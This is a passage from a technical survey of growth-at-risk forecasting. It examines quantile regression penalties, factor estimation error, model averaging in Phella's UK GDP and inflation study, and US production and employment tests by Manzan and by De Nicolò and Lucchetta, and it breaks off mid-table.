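Economists use factors partly to limit the extra loss from estimating coefficients. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of growth-at-risk and the Federal Reserve's deliberations, notes that a quantile regression on 123 predictors and a few hundred quarters forecasts nothing unless the coefficients are penalised. With 250 quarters, the formula would give an extra loss of more than 100% at the 5% quantile, though it is no longer accurate with so many coefficients. With five factors, the extra loss would be about 4.5%.

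### A penalty that matches the cost

To choose between models by their in-sample loss, one can add the expected gap back. Multiplied by $T$, this gives the quantile regression information criterion,

$$\sum_t \rho_\tau(\hat u_t) + \frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{f}\,k ,$$

where $\hat u_t$ are the in-sample misses. It plays the part for tick loss that Akaike's criterion plays for likelihoods. Phella takes it from Lu and Su, in *Jackknife Model Averaging for Quantile Regressions*, and uses it to weight several models instead of picking one.

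The quantile criterion's penalty varies with the quantile, unlike that of many other criteria. Manzan's criterion for choosing lags accepts another coefficient at any quantile if it lowers the in-sample loss by about $\log T/(2T)$, or 2.3% with 100 observations. At the 5% quantile, a useless coefficient lowers the in-sample loss by 2.2% on average, barely below Manzan's threshold, while the quantile criterion requires 4.5%. At the median, the quantile criterion requires only 1.6%, so Manzan's is stricter.

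However, $f$ is unknown and is usually estimated from the gap between two quantiles of the regression's residuals, one on each side of $\tau$. With 109 quarters, the bandwidth that Phella uses implies the 2.7% and 17.3% quantiles for $\tau = 0.1$. For $\tau = 0.05$, the lower one would be the 0.9% quantile, which is essentially the lowest residual. Phella warns that the criterion may perform less well at extreme quantiles and considers only those from 10% to 90%.

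### Choosing the best fit makes it worse

The in-sample gain and the out-of-sample loss are equal on average. They are also linked within each sample, because both equal $f\delta^2/2$ for the same error in the coefficients. *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models* (Hansen, 2010) proves for a broad class of criteria that, given the size of the in-sample overfit, the expected out-of-sample loss over an equally long period is the same size. A model that fits unusually well by chance can therefore be expected to forecast unusually badly.

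This matters most when a researcher compares many models and keeps the one that fits best. Suppose ten candidate factors are all useless and unrelated to one another. The best-fitting one overfits by 3.8 times as much, on average, as a factor chosen beforehand. At the 5% quantile with 100 observations, it would raise the out-of-sample loss by about 8.5%, compared with 2.2% for the factor chosen beforehand. The information criterion does not correct for this because its penalty assumes that the model was chosen before looking at the data. Hansen argues that this problem makes the standard criteria unsuitable for choosing among many models.

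His second conclusion favours forecasting tests. A larger model is at a disadvantage out of sample, so it is very unlikely to beat a smaller one by chance. A better forecast from the larger model is therefore stronger evidence for it than a better in-sample fit.

Re-estimating the model as data accumulate reduces the handicap. Hansen shows that when the sample grows from $n$ to $n+m$ observations, the total handicap over the $m$ forecasts is proportional to $k\log(1+m/n)$ instead of $k\,m/n$. If the sample doubles from 100 to 200 quarters, re-estimation makes the handicap 0.69 times as large, or about 8% for five factors at the 5% quantile. A rolling window does not provide this reduction, and with a window of 60 quarters the handicap would be about 19%.

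### How far to trust these numbers

The derivation assumes that the observations are independent, that the sample is large, and that the errors have the same distribution whatever the predictors. None of these assumptions quite holds for GDP growth. Overlapping forecasts, such as growth over the next four quarters made every quarter, contain fewer independent observations than quarters, which increases the forecast loss from estimating each coefficient. Fat tails also increase it. With Laplace errors, which have fatter tails than normal errors, estimating a coefficient adds 2.9% to the loss at the 5% quantile, compared with 2.2% for normal errors.

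The third assumption is awkward because growth-at-risk is interesting only if predictors change the width or shape of the distribution. Giessing and He also give a formula that doesn't need it. The factor $k\,\tau(1-\tau)/f$ becomes the trace of a matrix that weights each date by its own density, so dates with widely dispersed outcomes are weighted differently from calm ones. The argument keeps the same structure, but there is no longer a single percentage per coefficient.

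The large-sample approximation is weakest in the tails. *Specification Choices in Quantile Regression for Empirical Macroeconomics* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2022) cites a rule of thumb that standard quantile regression needs $\tau T/k$ to exceed 15 to 20. At the 5% quantile, this ratio is 2.7 with 40 years of quarterly data and three predictors, and 0.7 with 100 quarters and seven coefficients. The paper also tests estimation methods designed for extreme quantiles. Their forecasts were very similar to those from standard quantile regression, so the bias that the rule guards against may be small in practice. Shrinking the coefficients towards zero did generally improve the tail forecasts, as one would expect if estimation error was making them less accurate.

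### The largest factors need not be the useful ones

Even with a long sample, the estimated factors may be the wrong predictors. Principal components analysis ranks factors by how much of the panel they explain, which depends on which series the statistical agencies happen to publish. Adding twenty more price indices to a panel makes the price factor explain more of it, but doesn't make prices more informative about growth.

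In a panel of 100 standardised series, a factor that completely drives five series and has no effect on the rest explains 5% of the variance. If other factors already explain 30%, adding this one reduces the remaining variance by about 7%. The common Bai and Ng criterion requires a reduction of about 9% in a panel with 100 dates, so it would leave the factor out even if those five series were the best predictors of growth. The forecaster could add more factors until this one was included, but estimating each extra coefficient would add error to the forecast.

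### Factors for the mean and factors for the spread

Principal components find movements in the average level of the series, and the risk of a slump may depend on something else. *Quantile Factor Models* gives a simple example:

$$X_{it}=\alpha_i f_{1t}+\eta_i f_{2t}\,\epsilon_{it}.$$

The factor $f_{1t}$ raises or lowers the series together, while $f_{2t}$ makes them all more volatile without pushing them in a common direction. When $f_{2t}$ is high, some series jump up and others down, and principal components average these jumps out. The estimated factors therefore recover $f_{1t}$ but miss $f_{2t}$, however large the panel. Uncertainty of this kind may widen the distribution of GDP growth, but a QAR with standard factors contains no measure of it.

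A factor that shifts means in the panel can still predict the spread of growth, which weakens this objection. The Chicago Fed's financial conditions index is such a factor, and it predicts the spread of US growth. Whether factors from general macroeconomic panels also do so has to be tested, and some researchers avoid assuming that they do by estimating factors for a chosen quantile.

### When relations change

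The formulas above assume that the coefficients are the same in the estimation sample and the forecast period. Suppose instead that a factor's estimated coefficient is $\hat\gamma$ and its true coefficient in the forecast period is $\gamma$. Using the factor adds $f(\hat\gamma-\gamma)^2/2$ to the expected loss and leaving it out adds $f\gamma^2/2$, so the factor improves forecasts only if $\hat\gamma$ lies between zero and $2\gamma$. For example, a factor with an estimated coefficient of −1.0 in a sample dominated by the 2008 crisis would worsen forecasts if its true coefficient afterwards were −0.4. The factor would still be related to growth, with the expected sign, and a test on the later data might well detect that relationship.

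The coefficients of a QAR can also be unstable, but it has fewer of them. It is less clear how much instability matters in practice. Carriero and colleagues found some signs of it in US data, but not enough to change their ranking of methods. Hansen adds that selecting a model by its fit can produce a large gap between in-sample and out-of-sample performance even if every coefficient is constant. Poor forecasts from a factor model that fits well therefore don't prove that the economy has changed.

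### What lagged growth already contains

Factors from a macroeconomic panel mostly track the business cycle, and so does GDP growth. If a factor has a correlation of 0.9 with latest growth, only 19% of its variance is not already explained by latest growth, but estimating its coefficient adds as much error to the forecast as it would without the correlation. At the 5% quantile, the break-even effect, above which including the factor improves the forecast, therefore rises from 0.21 to 0.48 standard deviations of the error.

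Other predictors may add little to a model that already includes past growth. In *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall*, Du, Escanciano and Pei (2026) forecast the average of the worst 10% of growth outcomes in the G7 economies, a measure closely related to growth-at-risk. They tested whether a model with only four lags of growth omits information in financial conditions, investment growth and the term spread. At the 5% level, they did not reject the growth-only model in five of the seven countries. They rejected it in Italy, though not after adjusting for the number of tests, and decisively in the United States, with a p-value of 0.0009.

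A LASSO regression, which sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, then chose from 64 predictors to forecast the same tail average. For the United States, Canada and France, it added no predictors to past growth. For Germany, it added 16 coefficients on average and the forecasts got worse, as they did for Britain and Italy. Only Japan's forecasts improved. The American result is the most informative because a test had detected the omitted information, but it was too weak for the LASSO to include.

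Du and colleagues did find gains in a smaller model. When they chose among only the three tested indicators, the loss fell in five countries, and by 3.3% on one measure for the United States. They treat this result as exploratory because they had already seen which indicators the tests pointed to. They also used individual predictors instead of factors and scored a tail average instead of a quantile, so the study illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish whether it applies to factors.

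### Errors in the factors themselves

The argument so far treats the factors as known, but the forecaster has to estimate them. In regressions that forecast the mean, the error in the estimated factors can be ignored if $\sqrt T/N$ is close to zero, where $T$ is the number of quarters and $N$ is the number of series. In Phella's panel of 174 series and 109 quarters, this ratio is 0.06. Quantile regression needs many more series for the same number of quarters, because the tick loss has a kink. *Quantile Factor Models* reports that when the second step is a quantile regression on principal components, $T^{5/4}/N$ must go to zero, and in the same panel it is 2.0. That result is for regressions of the panel's own series on the factors, but the tick loss also has a kink when the dependent variable is GDP growth.

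These are conditions for trusting standard errors and tests, but forecasts are less sensitive to error in the estimated factor. If each of 174 series equals the factor plus independent noise with the same variance as the factor, the noise in the estimated factor has about 1/174 of the factor's variance. For a factor with twice the break-even effect, this noise raises the loss at the 5% quantile by about 0.05%, while estimating the factor's coefficient raises it by 2.2%. Phella's decision to treat the error as negligible when forecasting is reasonable in that case.

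It is less reasonable for a factor that only a few series share. With 15 such series, the penalty is about 0.6%. The conditions for valid tests also become stricter. *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings* (2021) shows that, even for the mean, $N$ must be replaced by $N^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is below one for weak factors and must exceed one half. For Phella's panel, $\alpha = 0.7$ reduces the 174 series to an effective 37 and raises the ratio from 0.06 to 0.28.

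Noise that series have in common does not average out. *Approximate Quantile Factor Models* (2026) finds that the errors in FRED-QD and FRED-MD, the standard quarterly and monthly panels of US data, are correlated both over time and across series. Standard errors for quantile factors that ignore these correlations understate the uncertainty, most of all in the tails. Outliers also make factors harder to estimate. In simulations for *Quantile Factor Models* where about 2% of the noise came from a distribution with extremely fat tails, principal components recovered the true factors poorly, and the usual criteria for choosing the number of factors almost always chose too many.

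Error in estimating the factors also affects how many to include. *Model selection criteria for factor-augmented regressions* shows that standard criteria do not reliably find the right number, even in large samples, and proposes a penalty that also accounts for this error. Ando and Tsay's criterion makes a similar adjustment for quantile regressions. The simple form of the quantile regression information criterion does not, so it will tend to favour too many factors when the panel is small or the factors are weak.

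## Forecasting UK GDP growth: factors against lagged growth

Phella found in an in-sample test that the QAR(1) omits a factor that helps explain British GDP growth. In a companion study, she used much the same data to forecast growth and concluded that latent factors are "relevant and important" out of sample too. Her best forecasts beat the QAR(1), but they rely more on a second lag of growth than on the factors, especially in the lower tail.

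### Data and models

Phella's panel has 174 quarterly series for the same 109 quarters, from 1991 to 2018. More than four in five are categories of household spending, such as fish and bicycles. The rest cover output, trade, prices, wages, money, lending, house prices, share prices and exchange rates. The panel has no interest rates, unemployment figures or business surveys, so its principal components probably track mainly consumer spending. Phella extracts two factors and re-estimates them each quarter using data up to that date.

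She forecasts annual GDP growth one quarter ahead, at nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. The five possible predictors, with their correlations with next quarter's annual growth in brackets, are the latest growth rate (0.90), growth one quarter earlier (0.70), inflation (−0.45) and the two factors (0.24 and 0.26). The intercept counts as a sixth term, and taking every combination of two or more terms gives 57 models. Of these, 46 include a factor and 26 leave out latest growth.

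Phella uses the first half of the sample to set each model's weight and the second half to produce 53 forecasts, which run from 2005 to 2018 if they end with the sample. She keeps the weights fixed throughout, partly to save computing time. The coefficients in her forecast formula have no date either, so she seems to have estimated them only once. That would make the test hard for every model, since the first half contains only the end of the early-1990s recession and the second half contains the 2008 crisis. It would be hardest for the factors, because a re-estimated factor can change its sign or scale while its coefficient stays the same.

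### Averaging quantile forecasts

Instead of choosing one model, Phella averages their forecasts:

$$\hat Q_{t+1|t}(\tau)=\sum_{m=1}^{57} w_m(\tau)\,\hat Q^{(m)}_{t+1|t}(\tau),\qquad w_m(\tau)\ge 0,\quad \sum_m w_m(\tau)=1.$$

The weights can differ between quantiles. Averaging helps when models err in opposite directions. Suppose two models put the 10% quantile at 0% and 2%, and growth turns out to be 1%. Their tick losses are 0.1 and 0.9, which average 0.5, but the average forecast of 1% has a loss of zero. The loss of an average forecast never exceeds the average of the separate losses. It can exceed the loss of the best model, so a few good models can beat an average that includes many bad ones.

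The simplest choice is to give each model a weight of 1/57. Phella compares this with two methods from Lu and Su. The first applies the quantile regression information criterion to the combined forecast:

$$\sum_t \rho_\tau\Bigl(\sum_m w_m\hat u_{m,t}\Bigr)+\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{f}\sum_m w_m r_m .$$

Here $\hat u_{m,t}$ is the error of model $m$ at date $t$ and $r_m$ is its number of coefficients. Both terms are piecewise linear, so the minimum lies at a corner where most weights are exactly zero. For growth, only two to six of the 57 models have a positive weight at any given quantile.

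In the second method, the jackknife, the forecaster drops one quarter, re-estimates every model on the others and forecasts the dropped quarter. She repeats this for each quarter, then chooses the weights that minimise the average tick loss of the combined forecasts. Lu and Su prove that, as the sample grows, these weights achieve the lowest possible out-of-sample loss for a combination of the candidate models, even if every model is wrong. In Phella's application, however, neighbouring annual growth rates share three of their four quarters, so the remaining observations still contain most of the information in the dropped one. This may partly explain why the jackknife puts more weight on large models than the criterion does.

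Phella also tries weights based on the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria. These weights are almost equal, between 0.010 and 0.022 for every model and quantile, and forecast about as well as equal weights. This is probably because her formula doesn't multiply the log of the average loss by the number of observations, as the standard Akaike criterion does. With 54 quarters, a model with a 5% lower loss would get about 16 times the weight under the standard criterion, but only about 5% more under Phella's formula. Her study therefore provides little evidence of how well these two criteria would work in their usual form.

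Model averaging should help less when the outcome is more predictable. *Expected Shortfall Model Averaging* (Wu, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) simulated forecasts of the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, using 100 observations. When the predictors explained 10% of the variance, the excess squared error was 0.31 for the averaged forecast and 1.04 for the full model. When they explained 80%, the errors were 1.28 and 1.49. Latest growth alone explains about 82% of the variance of next quarter's annual growth in Britain, so Phella's setting is closer to the second case.

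### Tick loss

The table gives average tick losses for the QAR(1), the full model with all five predictors and the two best averages. Growth appears to be measured as a fraction, so a loss of 0.0010 is 0.1 percentage points.

| Quantile | QAR(1) | Full model | Criterion-weighted average | Jackknife average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 |
| 20% | 0.0029 | 0.0033 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 |
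| 30% | 0.0033 | 0.0030 | 0.0022 | 0.0025 |
| 40% | 0.0035 | 0.0034 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 |
| 50% | 0.0035 | 0.0031 | 0.0028 | 0.0031 |
| 60% | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.0029 | 0.0031 |
| 70% | 0.0028 | 0.0027 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 80% | 0.0022 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |
| 90% | 0.0016 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 0.0013 |

The criterion-weighted average beats the QAR(1) at all nine quantiles, with a relative loss ranging from 0.67 at the 30% quantile to 0.94 at the 90% quantile. The jackknife average beats the QAR(1) at seven quantiles but does worse at the 10% and 20% quantiles, which matter most for growth-at-risk. The equal-weight average, which gives 81% of the weight to models with a factor, does worse than the QAR(1) at all nine.

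The full model's loss at the 10% quantile is 32% higher than the QAR(1)'s. By the large-sample formula, estimating its four extra coefficients from 54 quarters should raise the loss by only about 11%, so the relations Phella estimated on calm years probably also failed in the crisis. At the 90% quantile, the full model's loss is 31% lower than the QAR(1)'s. This is the study's best evidence for the factors, and it agrees with Phella's in-sample finding that the factor matters most at the upper quantiles. But the full model also adds inflation and a second lag of growth, and either could account for the gain.

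Phella does not test whether differences in tick loss could be due to chance, and a few quarters could decide the result. At the 10% quantile, the criterion-weighted average has a total loss over 53 forecasts about 2.1 percentage points lower than the QAR(1)'s. When growth falls below the 10% forecast, each point of the miss adds 0.9 to the loss. If the averaged forecasts were lower than the QAR(1)'s by a total of 2.4 points in two or three quarters of the 2008–09 slump, those quarters alone would explain the whole difference.

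### Coverage and the interval score

Phella's second measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall in a band around each quantile, which should be 10%. She finds significant departures from 10% at five of the nine quantiles for the QAR(1), the full model and the jackknife average, and at two for the criterion-weighted average. The Akaike-weighted average has only one significant departure, although its tick loss is higher than the QAR(1)'s at every quantile.

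One reason for the conflict is that a band can have the right coverage even when it is in the wrong place. A band meant to run from the 5% to the 15% quantile would also contain 10% of outcomes if it actually ran from the 20% to the 30% quantile. Phella prefers bands because growth falls below a high quantile most of the time whatever the model, which she thinks would make forecasts of the upper tail look better than they are. For growth-at-risk, though, it matters how often growth fell below the 10% quantile forecast, and the coverage of a band around that forecast doesn't measure this.

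The interval score also accounts for the size of the misses. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show why coverage and width aren't enough. They simulated a series whose variance changes over time and compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 forecasts. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The interval from the true conditional quantiles had an average width of 4.00 and scored 9.55 (lower is better). The narrowest interval had an average width of 3.79 but scored 10.64. It shrank to a single point when the variance was highest, which is when a forecaster needs a wide interval. The third interval, which ignored current conditions, scored 16.09.

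Phella finds that, for growth, the criterion-weighted and jackknife averages have much lower interval scores than the other methods. However, the score is suitable for only one of her nine bands, the one around the median. Gneiting and Raftery define it for central intervals, which leave equal probability on each side. For a central interval with coverage $p$, the score equals $2/(1-p)$ times the sum of the tick losses at its two ends, which are the 45% and 55% quantiles when $p = 10\%$. For a band around the 10% quantile, the score penalises misses above and below equally, even though 85% of outcomes should lie above the band.

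In the tails, the symmetric score rewards bands that are too close to the median. If growth had a standard normal distribution, the correct band from the 5% to the 15% quantile would have an expected score of 3.13, while the band around the median would have a better (lower) score of 1.76. Phella mentions the option of an asymmetric penalty but expects it to make little difference. The error is large, though, so her tick losses are the better guide in the tails.

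Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage an application to Growth-at-Risk*, provide formal tests for comparisons of this kind. They compare interval forecasts from quantile models by how far their coverage departs from the intended level given the values of the predictors. Such a test can detect a band that contains too many outcomes in expansions and too few in recessions, which average coverage can miss.

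### Which models got the weight

Phella argues that the factors are relevant out of sample because the methods that forecast growth best give substantial weight to models with factors. The table shows the distribution of the criterion's weights and the loss of the resulting average relative to the QAR(1).

| Quantile | Relative loss | Weight on models with a factor | Weight on models with both growth lags |
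|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.013 | 0.937 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.231 | 0.769 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.339 | 0.906 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.741 | 0.805 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.362 | 0.728 |
| 60% | 0.91 | 0.329 | 0.671 |
| 70% | 0.93 | 0.475 | 0.386 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.349 | 0.547 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.589 | 0.234 |

The two weights can add up to more than one because some models contain both a factor and two lags. At the 10% quantile, a model with two lags of growth and no factor has 0.937 of the weight and models with any factor have 0.013, so factors contribute almost nothing to the 16% improvement there. The weight on models with any factor is highest at the 40% quantile, at 0.741, and most of it is on a model with both growth lags and the second factor.

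The gains over the QAR(1) are more closely related to the weight on models with both lags than to the weight on models with a factor. They average 22% at the five quantiles where models with both lags have more than 70% of the weight, and 9% at the other four. At the 90% quantile, models with a factor have 0.589 of the weight, but the gain is only 6%. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the nine quantiles are neighbouring and come from the same 53 quarters.

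Even the factor shares probably overstate what the factors contribute. The model with 0.937 of the weight at the 10% quantile has no intercept. Omitting it saves a coefficient, and an intercept is hardly needed in years of steady growth. But without one, the model forecasts zero at every quantile after two quarters of zero growth, and its quantiles tend to come out in the wrong order after negative growth. Other models in the average can supply the missing constant. At the 20% quantile, the entire factor share of 0.231 belongs to a model with an intercept, inflation and the first factor, but no lagged growth. The criterion may have chosen that model partly for its intercept.

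### Why a second lag helps

Annual growth changes from one quarter to the next because a new quarter enters the calculation and an old one drops out. If $g_t$ is quarterly growth, then annual growth is approximately

$$y_t = g_t+g_{t-1}+g_{t-2}+g_{t-3},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+g_{t+1}-g_{t-3}.$$

The QAR(1) uses only $y_t$, which does not show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. Adding $y_{t-1}$ supplies this information, because $y_t-y_{t-1}=g_t-g_{t-4}$. If annual growth has fallen from 3% to 2%, growth in the latest quarter was one percentage point lower than in the same quarter a year earlier, and the next quarter is likely to be weak too.

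Phella's correlations of 0.90 and 0.70 give a rough measure of how much the second lag helps. They imply that the best linear forecast of mean growth has coefficients of 1.49 on latest growth and −0.64 on growth a quarter earlier. Adding the second lag lowers the standard deviation of the forecast error by 23%. If tick loss fell in the same proportion at every quantile, a QAR(2) would have a loss of about 0.77 relative to the QAR(1), compared with a mean of 0.84 for the criterion-weighted average. The calculation ignores estimation error and treats the reported correlations as stable, so a real QAR(2) would probably do somewhat worse than 0.77, though it might still match or beat the criterion-weighted average.

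Such a gain does not require factors. If quarterly growth depended only on growth in the previous quarter, with a coefficient of 0.5, annual growth would have correlations of 0.89 and 0.67 with its first two lags, close to the British figures, and the second lag would lower the forecast error by 16%. If quarterly growth were unpredictable, overlap alone would produce correlations of 0.75 and 0.50, and the second lag would lower the error by only 1%. The gain comes from combining overlapping annual rates with growth that persists from quarter to quarter.

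To isolate the factors' contribution, Phella would have had to compare a QAR(2) with the same model plus the factors. Both are among her 57 models, but she reports separate losses only for the QAR(1) and the full model. An even stronger benchmark would forecast annual growth from past quarterly rates, since these include the rate about to drop out of the annual figure.

### Inflation

When Phella repeats the exercise for consumer price inflation, the QAR(1) has the lowest or joint lowest tick loss at every quantile except 40%, where its loss is 0.0023 and the full model's is 0.0022. The criterion-weighted average ties with the QAR(1) at the 30% quantile and has a higher loss at the other eight, by 40% at the 10% quantile and 58% at the 90% quantile.

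The weights do not fit Phella's interpretation of the contrast, which is that factors help forecast growth but not inflation. For inflation, models with a factor have all of the criterion's weight at the 10% quantile and 79% on average across the nine quantiles, compared with an average of 38% for growth. A large weight on factor models in the first half of the sample therefore does not indicate that they will forecast well in the second half.

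The second lag fits the difference between the growth and inflation results better than the factors do. Inflation's correlations with its first two lags are 0.92 and 0.80, which imply that adding the second lag lowers the forecast error by only about 3%, compared with 23% for growth. Averaging over models with a second lag could therefore improve inflation forecasts only slightly, and the QAR(1) was already close to the best forecast from past inflation alone. The factors are also less correlated with inflation (0.13 and −0.08) than with growth, so they may have helped somewhat with growth, most plausibly in the upper half of the distribution.

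## Forecasting US output and employment: the longer monthly record

Phella could score only 53 forecasts, and they cover a single recession. GDP is quarterly, so the longest tests of factor models forecast monthly series instead. For the United States, these are usually industrial production, an index of the output of factories, mines and utilities, and payroll employment, which counts jobs outside farming. From January 1975 to June 2011, there are 438 monthly growth rates for each of these series, compared with 146 quarterly growth rates for GDP.

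The monthly record isn't three times as informative as a quarterly one, however. Twelve-month growth rates measured one month apart overlap by eleven months, and monthly data add no recessions. The United States had six recessions in this period, including the one that ended in early 1975. If a 5% quantile forecast were correct, growth would fall below it in about 22 of the 438 months, and most of those months would be in a few slumps.

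### Manzan's test

Manzan uses his panel of 143 series to forecast annualised growth in production and employment over the next 3, 6 and 12 months. He scores every model against an autoregression with stochastic volatility, not against the quantile autoregression (QAR). The benchmark reads

$$y_{t+h}=m_t+e^{v_{t+h}/2}\,\epsilon_{t+h},\qquad v_{t+h}=\mu+\phi v_t+\eta_{t+h},$$

where $m_t$ is the mean forecast of an ordinary autoregression, $v$ is the logarithm of the error variance, and $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent normal errors. When $\phi$ is close to one, volatility stays high for some time after it rises. The forecast distribution can therefore widen and narrow, but it is always symmetric around the mean. Manzan chose this benchmark because it had forecast well in earlier studies, which attribute much of its success to the fall in US volatility after 1984.

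The competitors are the QAR, the factor-augmented version (FA-QAR) with three or five principal components, three models that use the LASSO to pick individual series, and the benchmark with five factors added to its mean. The table gives the test statistics for industrial production at the 5% quantile. A negative number means the model had a lower tick loss than the benchmark, and a number below −1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

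| Model | Recursive (3 / 6 / 12 months) | Rolling (3 / 6 / 12 months) |
|---|---|---|
| QAR | −1.15 / −1.63 / −2.49 | −1.20 / −1.58 / −1.85 |
| FA-QAR, three factors | −1.86 / −2.55 / −2.43 | −0.77 / −1.02 / −1.80 |
| FA-QAR, five factors | −1.75 / −2.40 / −2.73 | −0.95 / −1.22 / −1.64 |
| LASSO | −2.04 / −2.71 / −3.19 | −1.50 / −2.16 / −2.04 |
| LASSO, then re-estimated | −1.89 / −2.77 / −2.63 | −1.66 / −2.39 / −2.24 |
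| Three targeted factors | −1.99 / −2.62 / −2.84 | −1.66 / −2.42 / −2.35 |
| Benchmark plus five factors | −2.00 / −2.14 / −2.16 | not estimated |

### What the production results support

With recursive estimation, factors seem to help in the lower tail at the shorter horizons. At six months, the QAR's statistic of −1.63 just misses significance, while the three-factor model's is −2.55. The three-factor model has the stronger statistic at nine of the eleven quantiles that Manzan reports, and the QAR is stronger only at 30% (−2.14 against −1.78) and 40%. Neither model significantly beats the benchmark from the median upwards.

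At twelve months the three-factor model loses its advantage. The QAR has −2.49 against the three-factor model's −2.43, and has the stronger statistic at nine of the eleven quantiles. The QAR, which uses only past growth, also beats the benchmark significantly at all eleven. This may be partly because the benchmark, a standard stochastic volatility model, is poorly suited to long horizons. It treats successive errors as independent, which they cannot be when neighbouring growth rates share eleven months. Quantile regression does not need that assumption to estimate its coefficients consistently.

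The case is weaker still with rolling estimation, where both FA-QARs have weaker statistics than the QAR at all three horizons. The rolling window for the twelve-month forecasts holds 168 months, so only about eight observations lie below a fitted 5% line. Because the growth rates overlap, all eight could come from one recession. That is little data for estimating three or five extra coefficients, whereas the recursive window grows to about fifty years.

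Each statistic compares a model with the volatility benchmark, so none of them tests the FA-QAR against the QAR. The statistics also measure how reliably a model beats the benchmark, not by how much. If the QAR and the three-factor model both lowered the loss by 0.10 at six months, with standard errors of 0.061 and 0.039, the statistics would be about −1.63 and −2.55, as in the table, even though adding the factors did not lower the average loss. The near-tie at twelve months could likewise occur despite a large difference in loss. Manzan would have had to test the difference between the two models directly to determine whether the factors improve on the QAR.

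The last row of the table is the exception, because it compares the same model with and without factors. In that row the factors help significantly at the 5% quantile at every horizon for both production and employment, with statistics of −2.60, −3.41 and −2.56 for employment. None of the six statistics at the 95% quantile is significant. Manzan suggests that economic indicators are most useful in the tails because they might anticipate changes in uncertainty. But these factors enter only the mean, so they move the whole distribution up or down. A simpler explanation is that they give some warning of slumps. The tick loss penalises a shortfall below a 5% quantile forecast 19 times as heavily as one below a 95% quantile forecast, so lowering the forecast before a recession reduces the loss far more at the 5% quantile.

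Factors look somewhat better for employment than for production. At six months and the 5% quantile, the recursive statistic is −1.69 for the QAR and −2.71 for the three-factor model. The gap is wider with a rolling window, where the statistics are −0.61 and −2.39. At twelve months and the 10% quantile, the recursive statistics are −2.39 for the QAR and −2.88 for the three-factor model. At three months, though, neither model beats the benchmark significantly at the 5% quantile.

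### Choosing series instead of averaging them

Principal components ignore the target, whereas the LASSO starts from it. Manzan adds all the series to the QAR and minimises the usual tick loss plus a penalty on the size of their coefficients $\delta_j$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}}{T}\sum_{j}|\delta_j| .$$

A series receives a nonzero coefficient only if it lowers the tick loss by more than it raises the penalty. The result depends heavily on $\lambda$, which Manzan sets with a method from Belloni and Chernozhukov. Each outcome lies below its true $\tau$ quantile with probability $\tau$, whatever the distribution of growth, so Manzan can use random numbers to simulate how strongly a useless series would appear to matter. He records the largest such effect among all the series in each simulation, then sets $\lambda$ to twice the level that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of simulations.

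Manzan then tries two variants. In the first, he re-estimates the quantile regression on the selected series without the penalty, because the penalty makes their coefficients too small. In the second, he builds targeted factors, as Bai and Ng proposed for forecasts of the mean. He extracts three principal components from the ten selected series with the largest coefficients, or from all the selected series if there are fewer than ten. He repeats the selection at each quantile, so the factors for the 10% quantile and the median can differ.

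For production, all three methods have stronger statistics than the ordinary three-factor model at the 5% quantile, at every horizon and with either window. They also hold up better under rolling estimation, where the six-month statistic is −2.42 for the targeted factors and −1.02 for the ordinary ones. Manzan attributes this advantage to principal components having no relation to the variable being forecast. At twelve months with recursive estimation, the statistic is −3.19 for the plain LASSO and −2.63 for the re-estimated version, so shrinking the coefficients may have helped as well as choosing the series. For employment the ranking is less clear. At six months with recursive estimation, the statistic is −2.51 for the LASSO and −2.71 for the three-factor model, and the LASSO's rolling statistic is only −0.84.

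Some of the series the LASSO selects are not familiar predictors of growth. For both targets it often picks producer price indices, such as those for capital equipment and intermediate materials, with negative coefficients. It also picks the gap between the three-month Treasury bill rate and the Federal Reserve's policy rate, and parts of the purchasing managers' survey. With a rolling window, it selects the survey's new orders index only at short horizons and its price index mostly at twelve months. It often selects building permits and housing starts for employment but rarely for production.

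Manzan's forecasts from the 2007–09 recession show the effect of the extra information. At the end of January 2008, the recursive QAR's median forecast for production growth was still positive. The recursive LASSO's median was close to zero, and its estimated probability of falling production was above 50%. The recursive FA-QAR forecasts were similar but included a moderate recovery around the end of 2008. With a rolling window, adding the factors lowered the 5% quantile but hardly changed the median. The actual contraction was much deeper than any of the models predicted.

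A year later, the models differed in their forecasts of the recovery. The LASSO's median turned positive in June 2009, the month the recession ended, while the QAR's stayed negative until January 2010. The rolling FA-QAR still gave nearly even odds of falling production well into 2010. One episode isn't enough to rank the models, but in this one the factors' contribution depended on the estimation window as much as the test statistics do.

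### The same regression with and without factors

De Nicolò and Lucchetta (2016), in *Forecasting Tail Risks*, compare forecasts made with and without factors, which Manzan's statistics do not include. They forecast the 5% and 10% quantiles of US production and employment growth, again 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. Their panel has 164 monthly series from 1973 to 2014, and they produce between 362 and 369 forecasts per horizon, starting in 1984. They estimate three or five factors on a rolling 120-month window or an expanding one, and re-estimate both the factors and the coefficients for every forecast. The data are revised figures as they stood in 2014.

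For their main result, they compare the average forecast of the four factor models with that of the two models without factors. At the 5% quantile, the relative loss for production is 0.69 at three months, 0.62 at six and 0.63 at twelve. For employment it is 0.76, 0.67 and 0.68. These gains are very large and, unlike Manzan's, don't fade at twelve months.

The averages somewhat overstate how much the factors help. At every horizon and for both series, the two models without factors have a higher average loss than the rolling one alone, so the denominator is too high. The *On-line Appendix for “Forecasting Tail Risks”* (2015) gives each model's loss separately, so models with the same window can be compared. The table does this for the three-factor model at the 5% quantile.

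| Series and window | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, rolling | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
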